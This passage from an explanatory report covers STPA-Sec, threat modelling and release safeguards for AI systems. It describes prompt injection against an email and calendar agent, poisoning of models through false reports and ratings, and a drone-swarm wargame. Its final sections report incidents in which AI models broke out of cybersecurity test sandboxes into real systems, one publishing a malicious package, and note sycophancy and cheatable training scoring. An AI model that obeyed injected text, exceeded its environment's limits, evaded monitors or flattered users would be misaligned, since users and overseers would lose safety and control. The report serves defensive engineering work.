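*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to attacks. It keeps the four steps of STPA, but the team also considers deliberate causes when it looks for loss scenarios. For example, if the unsafe control action is a door controller closing a train's door after the train has started, the cause could be an overloaded computer or somebody jamming the connection.

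Young and Leveson wanted security teams to pay less attention to threats and more to the features of a system that let a threat do damage. A team can then start work without guessing who its attackers are. For example, a controller that rejects every command older than half a second is protected against late commands, even from attackers nobody had thought of.

The method is weaker on confidentiality. Yu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car's software update in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*. STPA-Sec directs the analyst to cases where the car accepts an illegal request or loses a valid response. Secretly reading the messages changes no control action, so the analysis can easily miss it. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) had already reported several limitations after a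 trial on a hybrid vehicle's battery system.

A data-flow diagram can fill much of this gap. Torkildson and colleagues used STPA-Sec on a three-metre model of an autonomous ship, then added five other methods in turn to see what each contributed. The data-flow diagram revealed five more threats, mostly unencrypted connections. Misuse cases, which describe what a malicious user might do, revealed two. Attack trees and a business-process diagram revealed one each, and a language for modelling social relationships revealed none.

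They also found more safety risks when they started with security than when they started with safety, and recommend that order. But they had already analysed the same boat with safety first, so they may have found some of the extra risks because they were looking a second time.

### A wargame with a drone swarm

In an April webcast, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University presented STPA as a way to analyse both the safety and the security of AI systems (SEI, 2026). *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, published a month earlier by SEI researchers (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), describes a wargame about drones that guard a military base. A single human operator supervises the drones through an AI agent, and a vision model looks for intruders.

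The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose safeguards. The attacking team used a modified version, starting from the harm it wanted to cause and working with incomplete knowledge of the system. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders put injury first and the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The attackers also worked out which tasks any such system would have to perform, and the defenders' design included all of them. The attackers identified one hazard the defenders had missed, a drone that nobody can control.

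Walsh and colleagues describe three attacks meant to keep a drone from raising the alarm about an intruder:

- The attackers disguise themselves as the base's own soldiers. This fails because the real soldiers wear machine-readable tags.
- They wear printed patches designed to hide them from the vision model. The wargame could not settle whether this would work, and the researchers recommend a practical test.
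- They create ambiguous signals in one place and enter at another. This succeeds, because the drone leaves its route to investigate anything unclear, and the defenders had no safeguard against it.

In the successful attack, the drone behaved as its designers intended, just as the train does when it brakes for a sticker, so a search for malfunctions would not have found the problem.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Many did not involve the language model, such as draining a drone's battery, jamming its radio and stringing up wires less than a millimetre thick. This supports Walsh and colleagues' view that the method directs attackers' attention to the whole system, whereas tests of generative AI often target only the model.

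They also conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The defenders missed more than half of the attacks, and no team used another method for comparison. The attackers had also learned to think about the system in the same way as the defenders, which real attackers might not do. Still, a wargame can reveal gaps in a design without the damage of a real intrusion.

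### An assistant that reads email

In an agent, a language model works on a task in rounds, and in each round it may call a tool, such as a function that sends an email. The agent's software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads in the next round. In STPA's terms, the model is a controller, its tool calls are control actions, and the results are feedback.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analyse an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. Suppose it can also read the user's inbox. The losses would include a leak of private information, a missed meeting, and colleagues who learn too late that a meeting has moved. The control structure might look like this:

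```
Employer and developers
   ↓ permissions, standing instructions    ↑ logs, complaints
User
   ↓ requests, confirmations               ↑ summaries, questions
Language model
   ↓ tool calls                            ↑ results, including text by strangers
Email and calendar services
   ↓ messages, invitations                 ↑ messages, invitations
Colleagues and strangers
```

The strangers at the bottom have no authority over the assistant, yet their words reach the model as feedback. This makes prompt injection possible, because a stranger can hide instructions in an email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this weakness to language models' failure to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Such an email can give the agent a new goal, whereas a false camera picture can only mislead the train's door controller about the doorway.

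In one unsafe control action, the assistant sends private information to someone not entitled to it. The table compares an accident described by Doshi and colleagues with an invented attack.

| | Model mistake | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting with Bob. The assistant moves the meeting and tells Bob why. | A stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the user's medical appointments to a certain address. |
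| What goes wrong in the model | It treats the reason as something Bob needs to know. | It treats the stranger's text as a request from the user. |
| Who gets the information | A colleague | Whoever the attacker chooses |
| How often it can happen | When a private appointment clashes with a meeting | As often as the attacker cares to try |
| A safeguard for this cause only | A fixed template for notices, without reasons | Keeping emails from unknown senders away from the model |

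Another possible safeguard is a second language model that checks every outgoing email. It could catch both kinds of leak, but it is much less effective against an attacker than against mistakes. Suppose it catches 99 percent of leaks. If the assistant would otherwise leak something by mistake once a month, a leak will now get through about once in eight years. An attacker, however, can send 100 emails with different wording in an afternoon. If every one of them fools the assistant and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one leak gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

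*Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that existing defences reduce the risk of prompt injection but do not solve the problem.

### Requirements for safe tool use

Doshi and colleagues, who include Hong and Kästner from the trail assistant study, want guarantees rather than just making failures less likely. They use STPA to decide what to guarantee, deriving losses from stakeholders' values as in that study and then choosing which losses are serious enough to address. For the calendar agent, this leads to two requirements. Emails about an event must contain only essential details and leave out private information unless the user has authorised sharing it. The agent must also promptly tell the other attendees whenever it changes an event.

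A program cannot check whether something is "essential", so they turn the requirements into stricter rules:

- The details of an event are private to everyone who is not attending it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that its recipient is not allowed to see.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to each attendee.

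Software outside the model would inspect each tool call before it runs. It could block the call, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it, and it could also force a call that the rules require, such as the email to attendees. If an injected instruction led the model to try to forward the medical appointments, the software would block that email just as it would block the explanation to Bob, without having to detect an attacker.

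The software must be told which data are private. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that provides only a few optional hints about what each tool does. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its results. If a label is "unsure", the software can ask the user. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, so a supplier who marks medical appointments as public would defeat it. They therefore suggest that companies limit their agents to trusted suppliers or have the labels certified.

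The evidence is a small formal model in Alloy, a language for describing a system and checking its properties by computer. The software checked every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. The agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants under the rules. The test used no language model or real mailbox, and the inspecting software is still a plan. The result shows that the rules can prevent leaks in a simplified calendar without making the agent useless, but it doesn't yet show how often they would interfere with real work.

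The rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as a cautious option, blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent would normally have to list the events to find a clash, and it must email the attendees after moving the meeting, which this option would block. Their more flexible alternative is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Even then, the new time of Bob's meeting depends on the private appointment, so under a strict reading of the rules the time is private too, and somebody has to decide that Bob may know it.

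An attacker could also exploit the rules. If the tool for changing events can add attendees, the attacker could inject an instruction to add them to the medical appointment. The privacy rule would then no longer keep the details from the attacker, and the rule about notices would require the assistant to email the attacker. The developers could prevent this by requiring the user to confirm every new attendee, but they would first have to notice that the privacy rule relies on an attendee list that the assistant can change.

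## From findings to safeguards, tests and release gates

Noticing that the calendar assistant can add attendees helps its developers only if somebody changes the software and makes sure that no later version undoes the change. To turn a finding into engineering work, the team states a constraint on what the system must not do and chooses a safeguard to enforce it. The team then writes an automated test, sets a release gate that rejects any version that fails the test, and monitors the running product for problems that get through. Each finding also needs an owner, a named person who will notice if one of these steps never happens.

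### One finding from start to finish

One finding for the image-sharing site was that 200 people could poison its model by reporting harmless animal-welfare pictures as violent. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) calls such reports "falsified abuse flagging". Spammers have tried the opposite on Gmail, reporting spam as legitimate mail to shift its filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

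The limits in this table are invented examples. The head of moderation owns the finding as a whole, and other people own individual steps.

| Step | For the false reports | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A group of users can teach the model to block harmless pictures on a subject they dislike | Head of moderation |
| Constraint | Outside users alone must not be able to make the model block harmless pictures | Head of moderation |
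| Safeguard | Each account can help decide at most two training labels a week, and moderators check a random tenth of the labels that come from reports | Data engineer |
| Automated test | The new model classifies 300 harmless pictures on each of 20 contested subjects, all labelled by staff, and a set of violent ones | Data scientist |
| Release gate | The pipeline rejects the model if it blocks more than 12 of the 300 on any subject, or misses more than 5 percent of the violent pictures | MLOps engineer |
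| Monitor | An alert goes out when moderators uphold three times as many appeals as usual on one subject within a day | Engineer on call |
| Rollback | The site returns within 30 minutes to the last model trained before the false reports began, and restores the blocked pictures | Engineer on call |

If each label takes five reports, the limit cuts the false labels that the 200 accounts can produce from 2,800 a week to 80 (200 × 2 / 5). That may still be too many. In an early study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling only 1 percent of its training messages.

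In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline in 73 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 percent without the poisoned ratings. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share, so a growing site can't rely on honest users to dilute an attack. For false news and invented facts, the attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. An image classifier may react differently, and the site's team can test this by adding 100, 300 and 1,000 false labels to a copy of its training data and retraining.

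Attackers can get around a stricter limit on each account by using more accounts. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) simulated attacks on Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users rate one another's corrections to misleading posts. Each hostile account added a single rating. Five new accounts were enough to suppress 48 percent of the published notes in the sample, and 20 could suppress 85 percent. The simulation used an approximate copy of X's main scoring model, so the percentages for the real system may differ.

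The random check helps because it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious accounts. Suppose reports produce 5,000 labels a week and moderators check 500 of them, which takes about four hours at 30 seconds each. If 80 of the 5,000 are false labels on animal-welfare pictures, the moderators will on average see eight, and the chance that they see at least three is about 99 percent. They should judge the pictures without knowing that anybody reported them, or they may just agree with the report. Once they notice the pattern, the site can identify the accounts responsible and remove every label those accounts influenced, including the ones outside the sample.

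### Setting the gate and the alert

The gate tests each subject separately because a failure on one subject would barely change average accuracy. If harmless animal-welfare pictures make up 0.5 percent of the test set, and the model goes from blocking 2 percent of them to blocking half, overall accuracy falls by only 0.24 percentage points. Hillel and colleagues likewise saw almost no change in scores on a general knowledge test after their attacks. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of carefully checked examples that every new classifier must get right before launch. The site's 20 sets of 300 pictures serve this purpose.

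The threshold of 12 separates a model that still wrongly blocks 2 percent of pictures on a subject from one that now wrongly blocks 8 percent. If staff choose fresh pictures for each release, the first model has less than a 1 percent chance of blocking more than 12 of 300, and the second has less than a 1 percent chance of passing. But with 20 subjects, a model whose true rate is still 2 percent on all of them has about a 15 percent chance of failing at least one. A team that had to delay about one release in seven for no reason would soon start to ignore the gate, so it would be better to test a second set of 300 pictures on the failed subject before rejecting the model. The test also needs the requirement about violent pictures, because a model that blocked nothing would pass every other part.

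Patel and colleagues describe release approval as a combination of automated evaluation and manual review. The automated part is harder to skip. *Security and Privacy* points out that a pipeline can block any deployment that lacks the required checks or an expert's approval, whereas developers under time pressure may skip a step that is only recommended.

The alert counts appeals by subject for the same reason the gate does. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that about 20 percent of raters, working together, could suppress every helpful note with the bias they were targeting. The number of published notes with that bias fell, which made the attack easier to notice than careless rating of all notes. The site counts only appeals that a moderator has upheld, because attackers could file false appeals as easily as false reports.

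Rolling back to the previous model may not be enough if that model also learned from false reports. The site has to know when the false reports began so that it can restore a model trained before them, and it should practise the rollback beforehand. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. The full rollback took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

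### Safeguard patterns and how they fail

Originally, enough false reports could poison the model by themselves. Now they can do so only if the moderators' sample and the release test both miss them. Most safeguards work this way, by adding a condition to a minimal cut set, but a few remove a cause. The patterns below come mainly from *Planning for Mistakes* and *Security and Privacy*, with some examples added.

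| Pattern | Example | When it fails | Effect on minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | A moderator confirms each block | The moderator has seen hundreds of correct blocks and stops looking closely | Adds a condition: the reviewer must also be wrong |
| Undoable actions | The site restores a picture after an appeal | The harm is permanent, or the user does not appeal | None: it limits the harm afterwards |
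| Guardrails | A fixed list of banned words filters suggested email replies | An offensive reply uses none of the words | Adds a condition |
| Doer and checker | A controller brakes when a motion sensor shows the train leaning too far in a curve, whatever speed the model chose | The checker uses the same faulty data as the doer, or reacts too late | Adds a condition |
| Graceful degradation | The train slows down when its laser distance sensor fails | Nothing detects the failure | Removes detected failures as a cause |
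| Redundancy | Camera and radar both look for obstacles | Both fail in the same conditions | Adds a condition, if the failures are separate |
| Isolation | Advertising screens have no connection to the train's controls | A wrong prediction travels through a permitted connection | Removes causes in the isolated part |
| Least privilege | The moderation software can flag a post but not delete it | The permitted action is harmful enough | Removes the forbidden actions as causes |
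| Signed models | A delivery robot installs only model files that carry the company's signature | The company signs a poisoned model, or a thief obtains the signing key | Adds a condition for anyone replacing the file |
| Data provenance | The site can trace each label to the accounts behind it | Nobody identifies the hostile accounts | None until somebody uses the records to remove bad data |

Human review is often the first safeguard a team thinks of. If a moderator confirms 400 blocks a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one will appear about every two and a half days, and it is hard to stay alert for it. Kästner therefore suggests asking people for a decision only when such requests are rare and a mistake would have serious consequences. When mistakes are common, he prefers to show people the model's predictions as information and let them decide what to do. For example, a safety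 system can highlight passengers near the doors in a train operator's camera picture.

Signing would not have helped against the false reports, because the site's own pipeline trains the poisoned model and would sign it like any other. A signature proves who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training data was sound.

Kästner considers isolation less useful for models than for ordinary software, because a model usually does damage through a wrong prediction that other components accept. This is true of most mistakes, but hard to reconcile with the malicious code found in model files downloaded from Hugging Face. A company that loads other people's models has good reason to isolate them from its passwords and databases.

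Removing a cause can also create a new problem. For instance, keeping the train's door open after the sensor software crashes can leave the train stuck in the station. The team has to add that delay to its analysis, even though it is much less serious than an injury.

### SecMLOps and its pedestrian detector

In their SecMLOps framework, Zhang and colleagues propose a full version of this chain for security and divide the work among eight roles. A business stakeholder sets the security policy and a solution architect designs the system. A data scientist, a data engineer, a software engineer and a DevOps engineer build it, and an MLOps engineer coordinates them. A SecMLOps engineer is responsible for security tests, monitoring and incident response. Small teams may have to combine roles, which the researchers admit weakens the separation of duties.

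The life cycle has four stages: research and planning, design, development, and deployment. The team applies STRIDE in the first stage, after listing its assets and before setting security goals, requirements, controls and policies. The team can therefore consider the threats when choosing data and a model, which would be hard to change later.

The researchers applied the framework to an existing pedestrian detector for self-driving cars. They rated 16 elements of its data-flow diagram against the six STRIDE categories. Spoofing and tampering with input images were among the most likely threats. This led to a requirement to protect the integrity of the data, and then to several defences, including adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that the team has altered as an attacker would.

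They tested the defences on a public collection of street pictures from 27 cities. The table gives the detector's miss rate for reasonably large and visible pedestrians, averaged over several sensitivity settings. In the poisoning attack, each training label had a 10 percent chance of marking some other object, such as a tree, as a pedestrian. The other two attacks slightly changed the pictures that the finished model received.

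| Attack | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one calculated change to the whole picture) | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool (a step-by-step search for a very small change) | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Both changes to pictures together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences greatly reduce the damage from these attacks but make the detector somewhat worse when nobody is attacking. If we treat the averages as simple miss rates, the defended model misses 1.5 more pedestrians in every 100 on ordinary pictures and 20.7 fewer under the fast gradient sign method. It misses fewer people overall only if attackers alter more than about 7 percent of the pictures, and on most streets the share is presumably close to zero. A safety engineer could reasonably object to the defences on these grounds, and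 a team that assessed only security might overlook the objection. The total number of misses is not the only consideration, though, because an attacker may choose the most dangerous moment.

In a separate comparison of training runs, the miss rate rose from 11.3 percent without defences to 16.35 percent with moderate adversarial training and 23.65 percent with a version twice as strong. The defences also increased the average time to process a picture from 39 to 47 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11 centimetres in the additional 8 milliseconds, which is tolerable, but the delay could be much longer on a cheap computer inside a robot.

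Zhang and colleagues also set a release gate that requires a model to keep at least 80 percent of its baseline performance under attacks of the tested strength. They do not say how to calculate this from a miss rate. If it means 80 percent of the pedestrians that the defended model normally finds, a miss rate of up to 29 percent is acceptable, and the defended detector passes easily. If it means that the miss rate may rise by at most a quarter, the limit is about 14 percent, and the same detector fails under both kinds of altered picture. The engineer who programs the gate would have to choose between these definitions.

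Their other, more specific policies require both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer to approve each model version. The team must also keep a set of verified clean pictures equal to at least 10 percent of the training data, and have a "safe mode" model ready for emergencies.

The experiment compares a detector with and without defences, not a team that used STRIDE with one that did not, so it can't show that the analysis made the detector more secure. That link is open to doubt because, by the paper's own account, the decision to use adversarial training came from a discussion in which the data scientist demonstrated that an attack worked. In some tests, training-time defences alone also did as well as the full set, or better.

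### Red teaming and threat modelling

The data scientist's demonstration was a small example of red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. *Security and Privacy* contrasts red teaming with threat modelling, which is more systematic and can begin before any code exists. A red team usually needs something to attack, but it works more freely. It looks for loopholes and missing defences, whereas ordinary security tests check that the planned defences work.

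On the image-sharing site, a threat model might lead to the limit of two labels a week, and a test would confirm that an account's third label has no effect. A red team with 50 accounts might discover that deleting an account and opening a new one resets the limit. Like any other finding, this one should have its own constraint, safeguard and test, so that the loophole cannot return unnoticed in a later version.

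Kästner thinks red teaming should complement threat modelling, not replace it. One reason is that a red team that finds nothing may have tested only the upload page, while a threat model at least records which parts of the system somebody considered. A demonstration is more persuasive, however, because a manager who doubts that users could poison the model will find it harder to dismiss the risk after seeing a poisoned copy.

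### Whether analysis is the foundation

Suppose the image-sharing site had thorough tests and monitoring but had never done a hazard analysis or threat model. Its data scientists would probably set aside part of the labelled data for testing, as textbooks recommend, and some of those labels would come from the same false reports. Suppose the test set contains 50 harmless animal-welfare pictures, 30 of them labelled violent because of false reports. A poisoned model that blocks all 50 pictures would match 30 of the labels, while a healthy model that blocks none would match 20. The poisoned model would therefore score higher on these pictures, and a monitor that compared predictions with users' reports would also rate it higher. More testing of this kind would not help unless somebody asked where the labels come from, as a team does when it draws a data-flow diagram.

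OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in one of its model updates. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Within days it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions.

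This case only partly supports the claim for hazard analysis. OpenAI reports that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so they did not need a workshop to discover it. They had no release test for it. A hazard analysis might have led to one, but documenting the hazard without assigning it a test and an owner would have had no more effect than those discussions.

Monitoring can also find problems that nobody foresaw. When the price of bitcoin rose sharply in late 2017, people began using stolen credit cards, hijacked accounts and free trials to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Bursztein writes that Google could not have anticipated how large the problem would become. Its anomaly detection caught the miners because their use of the machines differed drastically from that of ordinary customers. The detector could do this without a description of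 the attack because it had a good record of normal use.

A monitor can fail without anyone noticing. According to *Security and Privacy*, an existing detection system would have revealed the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax very early, but an expired certificate had disabled it. Monitoring also comes too late when the harm is irreversible. For example, the operators of a driverless train should find out that the door needs a pressure sensor before a passenger is injured.

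Analysis therefore seems to be the foundation of some MLOps work, but not all of it. For the train door, analysis has to come first. For a product whose mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, such as suggested email replies, a team may learn more from a cautious release with good monitoring than from a second workshop. It still needs enough analysis to know that the mistakes are mild, and that judgement can go out of date. OpenAI says that a year earlier it had seen fewer people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. After the rollback, the company began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

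## Repeating the analysis when data, models or prompts change

Traditional hazard analysis suits a design that changes little after its review, but an MLOps team may retrain its model every month and edit a prompt several times a week. The team can't hold a two-day workshop after every edit, but last year's analysis may no longer apply.

Anthropic trains its models on reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and made every repaired environment pass review again. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Few companies can stop changes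 for a month, so a team needs a way to tell which changes require a new analysis and which parts of the system it should cover.

### The assumption register

An assumption register lists the conditions on which an analysis depends, each with a monitor that checks whether the condition still holds. The idea is close to one in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which derives warning signs from the assumptions behind an analysis. The delivery robot's register might include these entries:

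| Assumption | What depends on it | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop within three metres | The top speed, given a detector that works up to four metres | Measured distance of every hard stop |
| No more than 5 percent of trips take place at dusk | The estimated rate of missed pedestrians | Weekly share of trips around sunset |
| A remote operator answers within ten seconds | The decision to let a confused robot wait for help | Response times |
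| Robots do not wait in dropped kerbs | The claim that a stationary robot is harmless | Robots' positions compared with a map of kerbs |

Each monitor needs a limit that leaves time to act. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance, an alert at 3.5 metres gives the company a chance to lower the top speed before the robot needs more than the detector's four metres to stop. Some assumptions, such as that nobody has a reason to attack the robots, are hard to monitor. Each of these needs a date on which a named person will reconsider it.

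### What each change invalidates

A register covers changes in the world, such as drift, and changes the team makes. It helps to decide beforehand what each of the team's changes will require.

| Change | What the team should redo | Automated check that can reveal the need |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on similar data | Release tests, and any likelihoods based on the old error rates | Compare the make-up of the new data, and the errors for each group of people, with those of the original version |
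| A new data source | The data-flow diagram and the search for ways to corrupt the data | Reject data from any source that is not on the approved list |
| A new user group | The stakeholders and losses, and whatever follows from them | Watch for new languages, countries or types of account |
| A provider's silent model update | The model's failure modes, and its tests with the rest of the product | Ask the same 500 questions every night and compare the answers |
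| An edited prompt | The analysis of every constraint that the old wording helped to enforce | Run the full test set whenever the prompt file changes |
| A new tool or permission | The control structure, unsafe control actions and trust boundaries | Compare the tools and permissions in use with the approved list |

Retraining on similar data is probably the most frequent of these changes and needs the least new analysis. Adding a new user group can require the most analysis. For example, if the trail assistant's developers start advertising it to schools, children become stakeholders, and losses that hardly mattered for adult hikers may become the most serious on the list.

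The nightly check should compare individual answers as well as the total score. Suppose the results on about five of the 500 questions normally change from one night to the next. If 40 change one night, the provider has probably replaced the model, even if the total score is the same because as many answers became right as became wrong. Where the provider offers a fixed version, it is better to request it, so that the team can test an upgrade before deciding to adopt it.

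A team that examines changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Carlucci and colleagues, who reconstructed a generic AI company's controls from public documents, point out that code reviewers judge each change separately, not the overall protection that remains after many changes. They also found a named authority for widening a model's deployment before an audit, but none for narrowing it again. A register should therefore list who can withdraw a permission as well as who can grant one.

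### An assistant that gains the power to send email

An email assistant reads a user's inbox and drafts replies, which the user checks and sends. The hazard analysis is based on a person reading every message before it is sent. The developers now want the assistant to send routine replies itself, such as confirmations of meeting times. The change may take only ten lines of code, but the sending tool isn't on the approved list, so the automated check blocks the release until somebody redoes the affected parts of the analysis.

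The list of losses stays the same. The control structure gains a command directly from the model to the email service. In the fault tree, a leak of private information used to require both a model error and a careless user. A model error alone is now enough when the model sends the reply itself.

In an invented example, the assistant writes 200,000 replies a day, and one in 10,000, or 20 a day, contains something the recipient should not see. Users review the replies before sending them and catch 19 of the 20, so one gets through. If the assistant then starts sending a quarter of all replies without review, and these are as risky as the rest, five bad replies a day go out unread. Users still miss one in 20 of the other 15, or 0.75 a day on average. Leaks therefore rise from 1 a day to an average of 5.75, although the model has not changed.

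The threat model changes more, because a stranger who hides instructions in an email may now be able to send messages in the user's name. Previously, the stranger could do little more than spoil a draft that the user would read. If the recipients have the same assistant, a hostile email could also spread from one mailbox to the next by instructing each assistant to forward it, which was not a threat when a person had to press "send".

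The developers might respond by letting the assistant reply only to people already in the conversation, using a fixed template, and giving the user ten minutes to cancel. Each safeguard adds an assumption to the register, for example that the template has no room for free text. The permissions check should read what the email service has actually granted, because permission to send mail might come bundled with permission to create forwarding rules. The team does not need to repeat its analysis of how the assistant summarises messages, since the new tool does not affect it.

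### Predetermined change control plans

American regulators have a formal version of this approach for medical devices. A manufacturer generally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that regularly improves its model by retraining it could therefore have to apply repeatedly. It can instead describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

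The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It keeps the three parts set out in a December 2024 version with the same title, which explains them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms.
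- The modification protocol states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance. If a change fails for a reason that the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release it.
- The impact assessment compares the device with each change to the device without any, and discusses the benefits and the risks, including bias. It also explains how the planned tests keep the device safe, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

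The FDA's 2024 text also recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version, to guard against slow decline. Ten updates that each lower a patient monitor's sensitivity by half a percentage point would take it from 95 to 90 percent, even though each update looks harmless compared with the version before it.

Hypothetical examples in the same text show when a manufacturer with a plan still needs a new submission. The maker of software that analyses skin lesions has a plan for adding phones and tablets whose cameras meet a stated minimum. It can add two such smartphones without a new submission, but not a thermal camera or a version for patients instead of doctors. In another example, the plan covers retraining a model that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to determine the correct answers differently from how it had promised,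 so it needs a new submission even though the plan lists the change. The maker of a patient monitor also needs one when its retrained model turns out to predict a crisis before it starts and the company wants to advertise this.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes outside the plan, departures from it and most changes to the plan itself also need a new submission under the August 2025 guidance. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force, and a manufacturer that departs from the plan generally may not lawfully sell the device.

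The plans seem a good solution for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test. They require the analysis to come before the change, and they stop a company from choosing its pass marks after seeing the results. A company outside medicine could write a similar plan, though without a regulator it would have to resist rewriting the plan whenever an update failed.

A silent update by another company is harder to cover in a change control plan, because the manufacturer can't describe it in advance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the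 market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so regulators have yet to face this problem. An international forum of regulators has issued final guidance on change control plans for all medical software. The guidance assumes that the software's intended use will stay the same, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

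Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find secret information on another machine in a fictional setting. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left the internet open without either company knowing. The models mostly treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

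The table reconstructs some of the assumptions behind these tests from Anthropic's accounts.

| Assumption | Possible check | What it would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's machine cannot reach the internet | Before every run, a script on that machine tries to open several public addresses | All four incidents, before any attack |
| Every target is fictional | Somebody compares the invented company names with real web addresses | One incident, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real company |
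| The model can finish the task inside the environment | A trial run confirms that the target is online and the task solvable | Two incidents, in which the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its target |
| The model can stop | In a trial run, the model tries to end the task | Perhaps one incident, in which the model had been unable to abort |
| Somebody will notice an escape | A live monitor watches network traffic | All four, but only after the model had got out |

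The first check would have been the most worthwhile, because it takes seconds and covers every case. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic agrees that validating internet access and monitoring logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. By the end of August, it had concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now requires its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the configuration is wrong, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to dismiss signs that it is online.

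The connection script would not be enough for every test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The script would have found no connection there, so live monitoring is also necessary.

A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure like the ones in the train door, and a monitor that looks only at network traffic would avoid it.

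A company should also repeat the analysis of its test environment when it starts testing a more capable model. An open connection in an environment that contains only invented companies may not matter with a weak model, but it is a hazard with a model that can break into real systems. Carlucci and colleagues list a hazard that covers this case, in which safeguards no longer match the abilities of the model in use.

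### Learning from incidents and near misses

After an incident, a team should look for the broken assumption in its register. If it isn't there, the analysis was incomplete. If it is there but has no monitor, the team knows to build one. If a monitor gave a warning and nobody acted, adding another monitor will not help. Anthropic found this problem in its training environments, where reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

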